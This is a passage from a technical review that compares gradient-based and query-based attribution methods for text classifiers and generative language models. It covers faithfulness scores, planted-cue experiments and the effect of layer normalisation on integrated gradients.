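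Redundant words tend to worsen an attribution's comprehensiveness score, and words that depend on one another tend to worsen its sufficiency score. Real text contains plenty of both. The first-order argument explains why a gradient ranking should usually beat a random one, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular text.

### Whether the parameters are necessary

The derivation requires an estimate of how the output changes when tokens are removed, not knowledge of the parameters themselves. Anyone who can run the model can measure this change directly. Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, so it depends on the parameters only through the function they compute.

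Zhou and Shah (2022) provide the most useful experimental test in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They observe that computing comprehensiveness or sufficiency takes only the text, the ranking and the model's outputs, so one can search directly for a ranking that scores well instead of devising a formula whose ranking might not.

The method is a beam search that builds the ranking from the top down, without using gradients or weights. It tries each word in first place, scores these partial rankings by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and keeps the best 100. It then extends each of these with every remaining word, keeps the best 100 again, and repeats until the ranking is complete.

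Zhou and Shah compared this search with five established methods on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier (a close relative of BERT) and SST sentences, which average 19 words. One of the five, LIME, runs the model on many partial versions of the sentence, fits a linear regression to the outputs, and uses each word's coefficient as its score. Another, SHAP, estimates each word's Shapley value, also from partial sentences. The scores below are averages over every rationale length, from no words to the whole sentence, so they can't be compared with the UNIREX figures.

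| Method | Access to the model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Queries | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | Queries | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Deleting one word at a time | Queries | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
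| Random | None | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Every method that uses the model beats the random ranking on both measures. The overlap noted earlier at k = 50 also holds for the average over all lengths, so reversing a ranking swaps its two scores. Based on the table, reversed integrated gradients would have a comprehensiveness of 0.044 and a sufficiency of 0.525, both much worse than random, as the first-order argument predicts.

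Beam search scores best partly because it optimises the scores in the table. Zhou and Shah added random noise to the word ranks to test whether it also exploits quirks of the model, such as a word that matters only in one odd fragment of the sentence. Its scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods, but they remained the best even when the noise had changed the order of many words.

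LIME is stronger evidence, because it does not optimise the deletion scores and still beats integrated gradients by a wide margin. It probably benefits from measuring words in many partial sentences, since the deletion scores are also measured on partial sentences. The scoring also deletes words outright, while integrated gradients measured change from an embedding of zeros. The table covers only one model and one dataset, so it doesn't establish that querying the model is generally better than using gradients, but it does show that a ranking can do very well without access to the model's parameters.

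Access to the parameters is not enough either. The plain gradient uses them, but its lead over random is less than a third of beam search's. It also did worse than random sets in half of Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on language models. A gradient at a single point can poorly predict the effect of deleting whole words.

The information does have to come from the model being explained. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether attributions from an open language model can stand in for those of a closed one. The median agreement between two models' attributions, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.451 when the test deleted whole sentences but only 0.168 when it deleted single words. Pairs of open models, whose outputs do not vary from run to run, agreed no better on single words (0.165), so random variation in the closed models' answers can't explain the low figure. A ranking from another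 model may indicate which sentence mattered, but it is a weak basis for a token rationale.

### What gradients save

The main advantage of gradients is that they take little computation. One could estimate a gradient from queries by nudging each number in the input and running the model again, but a 19-token sentence in a BERT-sized model has 19 × 768 = 14,592 such numbers, and each needs its own run. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass, which takes only a small multiple of the computation for one run.

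The table below counts the passes for a text of n words, treating each word as one token and excluding the initial run on the full text. The search is the simplest version, which keeps only one partial ranking at each stage and runs the model twice per candidate word, once for each deletion score.

| Method | Passes for n words | 19 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or gradient times input | 1 backward | 1 | 1 |
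| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 backward | 50 | 50 |
| Deleting one word at a time | n forward | 19 | 500 |
| Search with one partial ranking | n(n + 1) forward | 380 | 250,500 |

For short texts, the queries rarely take too long. Zhou and Shah's simplest search took 0.38 seconds per sentence on one graphics card and reached a difference of 0.697. Keeping 100 partial rankings raised the difference to 0.720 but took 4.37 seconds, compared with 4.75 for LIME. They point out that people mostly use explanations for debugging and auditing, where a few seconds don't matter. For a long document, or for training that needs a fresh explanation at every step, the search needs too many queries to be practical. Searching over sentences instead of words takes fewer queries but gives a coarser rationale.

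Access to the model can also determine which method to use. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that companies offering language models through an online interface usually provide no gradients. Outside users therefore have to alter the input and query the model again. Anyone with the weights can use either method, and can reasonably compute a gradient ranking first, then check it by altering the input, especially for words that might be redundant or depend on one another.

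### Whether the win is built in

The first-order argument also invites an objection. If an attribution score estimates the effect of a deletion, and comprehensiveness measures that effect, then a high comprehensiveness score may show only that two versions of the same measurement agree. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They point out that when the rationale is a single word, the deletion score is itself an attribution method, known as leave-one-out. Using it as the standard tests whether another method resembles leave-one-out, not whether that method is faithful.

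They support the argument with an experiment on a BERT sentiment classifier, in which the winner depends on how the test alters the text:

- Deleting the top-ranked words put leave-one-out first, with a score of 0.541 against 0.477 for its nearest rival.
- Replacing those words with BERT's own guesses put Marg first, by 0.391 to 0.378. Marg scores a word by averaging over such guesses.
- Padding out the unimportant words put HEDGE first, by 0.978 to 0.935. HEDGE scores a passage by padding out the rest of the sentence.

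In each case, the test favoured the method that most resembled it.

Picard and colleagues find the same dependence in linear models. If the evaluator adds random noise to an input instead of setting it to zero, the expected change depends on the input's weight, not its value. The plain gradient then gives the relevant order. In the earlier example of two investments, wiping out the first does more damage, but adding a random sum of up to a dollar to the second makes more difference. On an image classifier, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods varied widely with the choice of replacement.

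The objection is correct for a linear model, where gradient times input and single deletion give the same numbers, so a win only confirms the arithmetic. In a deep network, a score computed from slopes can fail to predict what the model does with texts that have lost several words at once, and the last section described many cases in which it did fail. Because attributions regularly fail this test, passing it does provide some information.

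The gradient ranking can still win when the method of removing tokens changes. For Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, its win rate was 97.2 per cent when tokens were deleted, and fell only to 90.1 per cent when Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with tokens from other examples. For Llama 3.2, replacement raised the win rate to 83.4 per cent. On the short reviews of SST-2, however, the gradient rankings for Llama 3.1 were close to random with either method.

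The best reply to the objection comes from tests in which the right answer doesn't depend on deletion. Zhou and Shah built one by giving the SST sentences random labels, so that the original words no longer predicted anything. They then planted cues that did predict the new label and trained a model on the altered data, so the model had to use the cues to do well. One version added a word such as "awful" or "excellent" at the start or end of the sentence. Another added a short sentence such as "Not worth the money!", and a third swapped common words, for example using "a" for one label and "the" for the other.

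The table gives precision, the share of the k cue words that a ranking places in its top k positions. The figures are for the version in which both labels have cues.

| Method | Added word | Added sentence | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
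| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Every method beats a random ranking on every type of planted cue, which would be very unlikely if their advantage on deletion scores were only an artefact of the scoring. The margin is large when the cue is a single added word and much smaller for cues made of swapped words, where the evidence is spread over about a quarter of the sentence. Planted cues are simpler than most of what a model learns from natural text, so the methods may still fail on natural text.

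The order of the methods is less consistent across tests than their lead over random rankings. The plain gradient is far behind integrated gradients on the deletion scores, but it finds the planted cues more reliably in all three columns. When cues appear for only one of the labels, it is more reliable for two of the three types. Zhou and Shah explain the plain gradient's poor deletion scores by a mismatch between those scores and this kind of ground truth. A win over random rankings is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than a win over another attribution, because part of the difference between two attributions may come from how closely each formula resembles the test.

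## Which gradient method gives the most faithful rationales

The gradient methods differ less in faithfulness from one another than from random rankings, and their order is less consistent. As in comparisons against random rankings, the fairest comparisons apply every method to the same trained model.

### Four methods on five datasets

Chan and colleagues applied four gradient methods post hoc to BigBird classifiers. They ran integrated gradients with only three steps. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) followed by sufficiency (lower is better).

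| Dataset | Gradient | Gradient times input | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.142 / 0.256 | 0.078 / 0.342 | 0.085 / 0.340 | 0.119 / 0.258 |
| Movies | 0.184 / 0.107 | 0.148 / 0.137 | 0.122 / 0.172 | 0.134 / 0.219 |
| CoS-E | 0.331 / 0.352 | 0.249 / 0.385 | 0.254 / 0.403 | 0.216 / 0.378 |
| MultiRC | 0.222 / 0.120 | 0.225 / 0.260 | 0.225 / 0.292 | 0.162 / 0.222 |
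| e-SNLI | 0.313 / 0.380 | 0.205 / 0.446 | 0.195 / 0.448 | 0.308 / 0.414 |

The plain gradient beats three-step integrated gradients on both scores in all five datasets, though some of the margins are tiny, such as 0.256 against 0.258 for sufficiency on SST. The plain gradient also beats the other two methods on every score except comprehensiveness for MultiRC, where it trails them by 0.003.

This is weak evidence about integrated gradients as people normally use it, with many more steps. On SST, ten steps are enough for it to beat the plain gradient on both scores. Chan and colleagues varied the number of steps only on SST, so the order on the other four datasets could also change with more steps. Of the untrained methods, their main charts include only integrated gradients, which they call representative, although the plain gradient has a higher combined faithfulness score on all five datasets.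 The charts therefore make the trained extractors look better than they would beside the strongest post hoc method available.

DeepLIFT's better handling of saturation does not help here. It does better than gradient times input in three of the ten comparisons, worse in six and equally well in one. Chrysostomou and Aletras found similar results with BERT, where DeepLIFT performed closest to random of all the methods they tested.

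Pooling may explain part of the plain gradient's lead. Its token F1 against the gold rationales is exactly the same for all three training seeds on every dataset, which is very unlikely if the selected tokens depended on the model. Most likely, every token counted as selected, which would happen if the scores were never negative and the cut-off was zero. In that case, Chan and colleagues pooled each token's gradient into an unsigned score, such as a norm. The other three methods don't show this pattern, so their token scores could probably be negative.

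### The 2020 benchmark and the effect of pooling

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested pooling directly in an older benchmark, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They compared explanation methods on e-SNLI, long film reviews and tweets. For each dataset they trained three kinds of network: BERT; a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words; and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the text in sequence.

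The gradient methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through ReLUs. Each was pooled in two ways, with the mean and with the L2 norm. The other methods were LIME, Shapley value sampling, and occlusion, all of which altered the text. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with zeros. Integrated gradients was not included.

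To measure faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues masked from 0 to 100 per cent of the tokens in steps of 10, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the model's F1 score at each step. If a ranking puts important tokens first, F1 drops early and the area under its curve is small, so a lower area is better. The areas for BERT are below.

| Method | Pooling | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
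|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Gradient | Mean | 37.98 | 49.32 | 39.20 |
| Gradient times input | L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient times input | Mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Guided backpropagation | L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.47 | 39.26 |
| Guided backpropagation | Mean | 53.43 | 67.68 | 57.56 |
| LIME | – | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Occlusion | – | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
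| Shapley value sampling | – | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| Random | – | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

A gradient method with the L2 norm had the smallest area in all nine combinations of network and dataset. On e-SNLI, gradient times input with the L2 norm was best for all three networks, with areas of 37.05 for BERT, 31.55 for the CNN and 37.95 for the LSTM. On film reviews, which average 835 tokens, no method clearly beat a random ranking for BERT. The best area was 49.05, compared with 49.26 for the random ranking, and the gradient results varied by about nine points between training runs.

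For gradient times input, pooling mattered more than the choice of method. Switching from the norm to the mean worsened its area on e-SNLI from 37.05 to 56.98, slightly worse than random. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient did equally well with either rule. Signed scores are another possible cause, since every method that did badly on e-SNLI produces them.

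But signed scores should help in this test, because they rank words that support the label above words that oppose it. They did help in Zhou and Shah's RoBERTa experiment, where LIME and single-word deletion did far better than the plain gradient. The two studies used different models, removed words in different ways and measured different outcomes (F1 in one, probability in the other), so it isn't clear why they disagree. For gradient times input, it is safest to try both the signed sum and the norm on the model in question.

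The 2020 study also measured how much computation each method needed. For BERT on film reviews, occlusion needed about 120 times as many operations as the gradient, LIME about 750 times and Shapley sampling about 4,500 times. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods were the best overall choice, and later researchers cited the study when choosing methods for much larger models. The study is still useful as a warning about pooling, but it can't establish where integrated gradients ranks.

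Newer work on encoders has not settled which gradient method is most faithful either. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) tested DistilBERT, a small encoder, on SST sentences. Kancharla judged integrated gradients more stable and intuitive than SHAP or attention, but mostly by inspecting examples, and reported no deletion scores.

### Which output of a generative model to explain

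A classifier has one output per class, but a generative language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it writes a token. Anyone explaining the language model has to choose which of these probabilities to attribute.

When a prompt asks for a classification, researchers usually explain the label word. The difference between the two labels' logits is a better target than the logit of one label, since people normally want to know why the model chose one label over the other. Suppose a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative. The instruction raises the logits of both "positive" and "negative" by 4, because it makes any label word more likely, while "funny" raises only the logit of "positive", by 3. Attributing the logit of "positive" would rank the instruction above "funny", but attributing the difference would give the instruction 0 and "funny"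 3.

For a factual question, the target is often the next token, such as the first token of a name. For a whole answer with tokens r₁, …, r_m to a prompt p, the natural target is the log-probability of the full sequence:

log P(answer | p) = Σ log P(rⱼ | p, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁), for j = 1, …, m.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a single backward pass covers the whole answer. Each prompt token then gets one score for the entire answer, including its routine words. Attributing each answer token separately is more informative but takes longer. With 50 steps of integrated gradients, a 100-token answer needs 5,000 backward passes instead of 50. Earlier answer tokens also become inputs for later ones and can receive much of the attribution. Once a model has written "Albert", the token "Einstein" may depend more on "Albert" than on anything in the prompt.

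*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can build up over these generation steps and that score distributions vary considerably between methods. It proposes Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and needs no extra forward passes.

### Prompt words and special tokens

A chat model's input contains more than the text it has to classify. Brandl and Eberle (2024) found in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* that the tokens with the highest attribution scores were often structural, such as the marker that opens every input. These markers matter to the model's internal processing, so a high score isn't necessarily an error, but they don't explain why the model classified one text differently from another.

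Researchers can leave these markers out of the ranking, as they can with a classifier's special tokens. Leaving out ordinary prompt words is harder to justify, because they can affect the answer. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when the probe was launched. The model gave the right year, but in a garbled reply. Part of the heading "Passage" had a negative score, and changing the heading to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. A rationale used to debug a prompt should include such words.

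### Memory and time

Computing a gradient also takes more memory than generating text, because backpropagation reuses the intermediate results of every layer. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes each, keeping one vector per token and layer for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 260 megabytes. Each layer produces many such results, so the total can reach several gigabytes on top of the model's weights.

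Running the steps of integrated gradients one after another takes many times as long as computing a single gradient but needs little more memory. Running them in parallel saves time but multiplies the memory needed. Studies of models with 7 billion parameters or more have often left out integrated gradients because of the time or memory it needs, which is one reason there is little evidence on it.

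Methods that alter the input avoid this use of memory, but *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* calls their computing cost prohibitive for generated text. Shilpika and colleagues' own score is an extreme case. It compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown:

score of token t = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with t unknown)].

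To calculate the denominator, the method considers every token in the vocabulary as a replacement for t and weights each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. It needs no gradients or reference input, but Shilpika and colleagues report computing time in GPU hours, even for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### Gradients against the model's own explanations

Researchers can also ask a chat model which words mattered. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared such self-explanations with attention, the plain gradient and gradient times input. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI, FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and MedicalBios (identifying a medical occupation from a biography). They computed the attributions for the label word. In each text, they masked as many words as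 human annotators had marked, then recorded how often the predicted label changed.

This test was often useless on the original models. Mistral and Llama-2 were so biased towards particular labels on e-SNLI and FEVER that masking the entire input changed fewer than 2 per cent of predictions. No choice of words could therefore do well. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task to address this and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of labels that masking changed in the fine-tuned models, averaged over all three.

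| Masked words | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 47.2 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| Gradient times input | 44.4 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Attention | 34.9 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Self-explanation | 23.9 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Gold rationale | 50.3 | 17.0 | 18.9 |
| Random | 27.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Entire input | 69.1 | 24.0 | 76.9 |

Both gradient methods beat random words for every model and task. They also beat self-explanations, except for Llama-3 on MedicalBios, where the plain gradient changed 15.2 per cent of labels and self-explanations changed 16.1 per cent. Neither gradient method is consistently better. Each wins four of their nine comparisons, and they tie in one. On e-SNLI, self-explanations did worse than random words on average. This may be partly because some models named too few words or words that were not in the text, which left fewer words to mask.

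The gold rationales beat both gradient methods in seven of the nine cases. In the UNIREX comparison, by contrast, integrated gradients beat the gold rationales. But masking the gold words can change the correct answer as well as the model's. One e-SNLI example pairs "five children playing soccer" with "ten children playing", and annotators marked the two numbers. With both numbers masked, the sentences no longer contradict each other, so a good model should change its answer. The high flip rate for gold rationales therefore partly measures how well the models do the task.

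Brandl and Eberle judged self-explanations more favourably. The current version of their study covers Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen 3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). It tests faithfulness on SST and on news articles about forced labour, which average 945 tokens. As they masked tokens, they tracked the probability of the correct answer minus that of the alternative, using only texts the model had classified correctly.

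Masking the first 5 to 10 per cent of tokens had the largest effect when the tokens came from the model's own explanation. However, a self-explanation is an unordered set of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered it by repeatedly choosing the tokens whose removal lowered the probability difference most. The test uses the same measurement, which gave the self-explanations an advantage over the gradient rankings. In random order, the self-explanations had a weaker effect. The results show that the models named some words that mattered, but not that the models could have ranked them this well themselves.

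### Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients

Brandl and Eberle also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, using fixed rules to divide each unit's share among its inputs. The version they used, with rules designed for transformers, was consistently more faithful than gradient times input.

LRP still favoured different evidence than the human annotators did. In the news articles, both post hoc methods tended to pick out names of publishers, places and people. Common function words made up 12 to 25 per cent of their top tokens and 34 to 39 per cent of human rationales. A model could be using a publisher's name as a shortcut, so this difference doesn't show that the attributions were wrong. But masking the top tokens changed the prediction less than masking the ordered self-explanations did, so the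 top ranks probably included some tokens of little importance.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of integrated gradients and gradient times input on a generative model. It tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual recall (Known 1000), reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) and film reviews (IMDb). For each method, it reports two faithfulness results and the difference between them. A larger difference should mean the method's ranking of tokens separates important ones from unimportant ones more clearly.

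| Task | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Known 1000 | 8.69 | 14.57 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | 29.15 | 61.61 |
| IMDb | 1.69 | 11.12 |

Integrated gradients has the larger difference on all three tasks, and more than twice as large on reading comprehension. This is hard to reconcile with *Jacobian Scopes*, which reported that integrating from a zero reference made attributions for large language models worse. Some of the disagreement could come from pooling and the choice of target output, since *Jacobian Scopes* pools integrated gradients with the L2 norm and uses its own target output.

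Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with two gradient methods (gradient times input and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) and with LIME, occlusion and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They explained whole responses from six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Their score usually beat the other methods or came close. However, they used only seven prompts, and their deletion test replaced tokens, as their score does to measure importance. The results aren't enough to rank the gradient methods.

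### Which method to use

For an encoder classifier such as BERT, integrated gradients with at least 50 steps is a reasonable default. With enough steps, it beats the plain gradient on deletion scores for BigBird and RoBERTa, and it slightly outperforms gradient times input and DeepLIFT on BERT. The evidence is moderate at best. Both improvements over the plain gradient come from SST, whose sentences average fewer than 20 words, and the plain gradient identified Zhou and Shah's planted cues more reliably. If time allows only one backward pass, the plain gradient with an L2 norm is the best-supported choice. Three-step integrated gradients takes more compute and did worse on all five UNIREX datasets.

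Integrated gradients is worth trying first for explaining a label word or short answer from a generative model with open weights. Gradient times input is an alternative that needs less computation. The evidence for this order is weak because it comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model. LRP is a good alternative where someone has already written the rules for the model's architecture, but none of these studies compares it directly with integrated gradients. Comparing the rationales with random words is essential for any method, because the plain gradient often did worse than random words in Basu and Chakraborty's tests. There is not yet enough evidence to recommend any gradient method as a default for long answers.

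## When attributions miss what the model uses

Attribution methods can disagree completely about a single word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that mentions "eastwood". For the same BERT classifier and the same sentence, the plain gradient with an L2 norm scored that word highest, gradient times input and LIME scored it lowest, and integrated gradients scored it in between. Nobody knows how much the model relied on the name, so the example can't show which method was right. To avoid this problem, Bastings and colleagues, like Zhou and Shah, trained models on data to which they had added the evidence themselves.

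### Planting a cue and looking for it

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a rule that links one or two tokens to a label. The tokens must not occur anywhere in the original data.
2. Copy a sample of the original texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and relabel each copy according to the rule. Adding the copies makes the dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the cue.
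4. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
5. Check that the first model gets almost every text in the cue test set right, and that the second does no better than chance.
6. Rank the tokens of these texts with each attribution method and see whether the planted tokens come first.

Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token does so only if another special token is also present. In the third, the same two tokens always appear, and their order determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that neither token predicts the label by itself. Real cues can also depend on a combination of tokens. Earlier studies found that sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely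 ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and "3" alone would be no use to them.

In the step 5 check, models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7 per cent of the cue texts right, and models trained on the original data got 50 per cent. The results were similar when the cue always contradicted the text's original label, so the models can't have been getting the answer from the rest of the review. The check is less conclusive for the two-token rules. Neither test set has texts with only one of the two planted tokens, so a model that had learned to use only one would also have passed.

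### The order of methods depends on the model

Bastings and colleagues scored each method with Zhou and Shah's precision measure, setting k to 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. They tested the three rules on SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the mean precision over the nine combinations of rule and dataset, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Integrated gradients used 100 steps. The "mask" row uses the unknown token for the LSTM, which has no mask token.

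| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference, logit | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, mask reference, logit | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, mask reference, probability | 0.43 (0.27–0.80) | 0.80 (0.63–1.00) |
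| Integrated gradients, padding reference, logit | 0.36 (0.14–0.79) | 0.82 (0.67–1.00) |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) |

On BERT, the gradient's norm finds the cue almost every time, and no version of integrated gradients comes close on average. With a padding reference and the probability as target, the precision of integrated gradients falls as low as 0.10, no better than random rankings on the LSTM. On the LSTM, the gradient's norm scores lower than every version of integrated gradients in the table. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap on BERT appears in nearly every combination.

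The case for integrated gradients as the default for BERT-like classifiers rests on deletion scores for ordinary text, and these results complicate it. The gradient's norm is the better first choice for someone who suspects that a classifier has learned a simple verbal shortcut.

Precision can also make a method look more useful than it is. With a mask reference and the logit as target, integrated gradients has a precision of 0.62 for the token-in-context rule on IMDB, so it usually finds at least one of the two tokens. But a reader would have to go 110 tokens down the ranking, on average, to find both. A top-10% rationale would often include only one of them, and the reader couldn't tell from it that the other was missing.

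### Why two methods scored the same on BERT

On BERT, gradient times input and zero-reference integrated gradients have the same precision to two decimal places in all nine combinations. It makes no difference whether integrated gradients takes 100 steps or 1,000, or whether it explains the logit or the probability. The likely reason is layer normalisation, which BERT applies to each token's embedding before anything else happens to it. The operation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

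LN(x) = (x − μ) / √(v + ε),

where μ and v are the mean and variance of the coordinates and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Learned weights follow, but they don't affect the argument.)

Layer normalisation turns the embedding (3, 1, −1) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). Halving the embedding to (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) gives the same result if we ignore ε, because the mean and the standard deviation halve too. So the length of the vector has no effect on anything later in the network.

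Now suppose the model's output is the first normalised coordinate, 1.22. Its gradient with respect to the embedding is (0.102, −0.204, 0.102), so gradient times input is

3 × 0.102 − 1 × 0.204 − 1 × 0.102 = 0.

The score is zero even though the output depends entirely on this embedding. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) proves more generally that when rescaling a vector doesn't change a function's value, the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and multiplying the vector by c divides the gradient by c.

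In practice ε is not quite zero, so a small score survives. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out how much. If R is the gradient-times-input score just after layer normalisation, the score just before it is

ε / (v + ε) · R.

They call this a relevance collapse, because v is usually far larger than ε.

The same formula shows what integrated gradients does. With a zero reference, every point on the path is the real input multiplied by some α between 0 and 1. All the embeddings shrink together, the normalised vectors hardly change, and so R hardly changes either. The variance becomes α²v, and the method multiplies the gradient by x instead of αx, which brings in a further factor of 1/α. The score from one step is therefore

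(1/α) · ε / (α²v + ε) · R ≈ (1/α³) · (ε/v) · R.

The factor 1/α³ is the same for every token, so each step gives the same token ranking as gradient times input at the real input. Averaging the steps can't change that ranking.

Almost all of the change in the model's output between the reference and the real input happens very close to the reference. If ε is 10⁻¹² and v is 0.0025, for example, it happens around α = 1/50,000, and a thousand equal steps miss it. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that, for any fixed number of steps, zero-reference integrated gradients through layer normalisation go to zero as ε does.

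### How far the explanation goes

The mathematics is solid, but applying it to this experiment is an inference. Bastings and colleagues report that the two methods nearly match but don't derive why, and they don't specify whether the embeddings they scaled included BERT's position vectors. If they had scaled only the word vectors, the fixed position vectors would have made the normalised result change along the path, and the two methods should have differed. The near-perfect match suggests that they scaled the whole embedding. The LSTM also fits this explanation, since it has no layer normalisation and the two methods give different results there.

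Integrated gradients can avoid this problem on a transformer by using a mask reference, because the path then changes each embedding's direction as well as its length. In the UNIREX experiment on SST, the convergence gap shrank steadily as Chan and colleagues added steps, which would not have happened on a path that only rescaled whole embeddings. But the problem undermines the original argument for a zero reference. Sundararajan and colleagues chose zeros because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, and layer normalisation discards those differences in length.

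The argument accounts for the agreement between the two methods better than it accounts for their poor performance. Tiny scores can still rank tokens correctly, since the factor ε/(v + ε) is similar for tokens with similar variances. Ali and colleagues themselves found that gradient times input beat a random ranking on all seven of their text datasets. They started from a text of unknown tokens, restored the real ones from most to least relevant, and measured the average probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, gradient times input scored 0.847, compared with 0.664 for a random ranking.

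For the single-token rule on IMDB, gradient times input ranked the planted token first in 59 per cent of reviews, yet the token's average position was 106. Its average position in the other 41 per cent must have been around 257, close to the bottom of the ranking. So the token probably had a large score in nearly every review, but often with the wrong sign. Ali and colleagues saw something similar in a transformer that classifies images of digits, where the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it was supposed to explain.

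Layer normalisation may also explain why the gradient's norm did so well. *Observable Propagation* (2023) shows that the operation removes only two directions from the gradient passing back through it: that of the centred embedding and that in which all coordinates increase equally. BERT's embeddings have 768 coordinates, so the norm loses very little. Gradient times input, however, measures the gradient along the embedding, which is a combination of the two missing directions. Averaging the gradient's coordinates measures it along the second missing direction. In the three-coordinate example, the mean of the gradient's coordinates is zero, but its L2 norm is 0.25.

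This would explain why the mean had poor precision on BERT. However, Atanasova and colleagues found that the mean did as well as the norm for the plain gradient. They may have averaged absolute values, which some attribution software returns by default.

Ali and colleagues also propose a fix, which treats the attention weights and the denominators in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass, then computes gradient times input as usual. This is a form of LRP and needs no extra passes. It raised the SST-2 score from 0.847 to 0.908, and changing layer normalisation alone raised it to 0.907. Scores improved on all seven text datasets. Mehri and colleagues applied the same idea to image transformers, where it improved gradient times input only slightly but improved several other gradient methods substantially.

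### Cues inside a prompt

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, ran a similar test on generative models. Their prompts contain worked examples, all but one of which fit two different rules. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. The remaining example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", fits only the first rule. The model then has to apply the rule to "i", and only that example shows that the right answer is "iii".

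Ye and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on tasks where the model has to work out a rule by comparing one decisive example with another. They kept only the questions that the models answered correctly. For each question, they added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example ranked first. They also checked whether it ranked in the top two, since the model needs a second example for the comparison.

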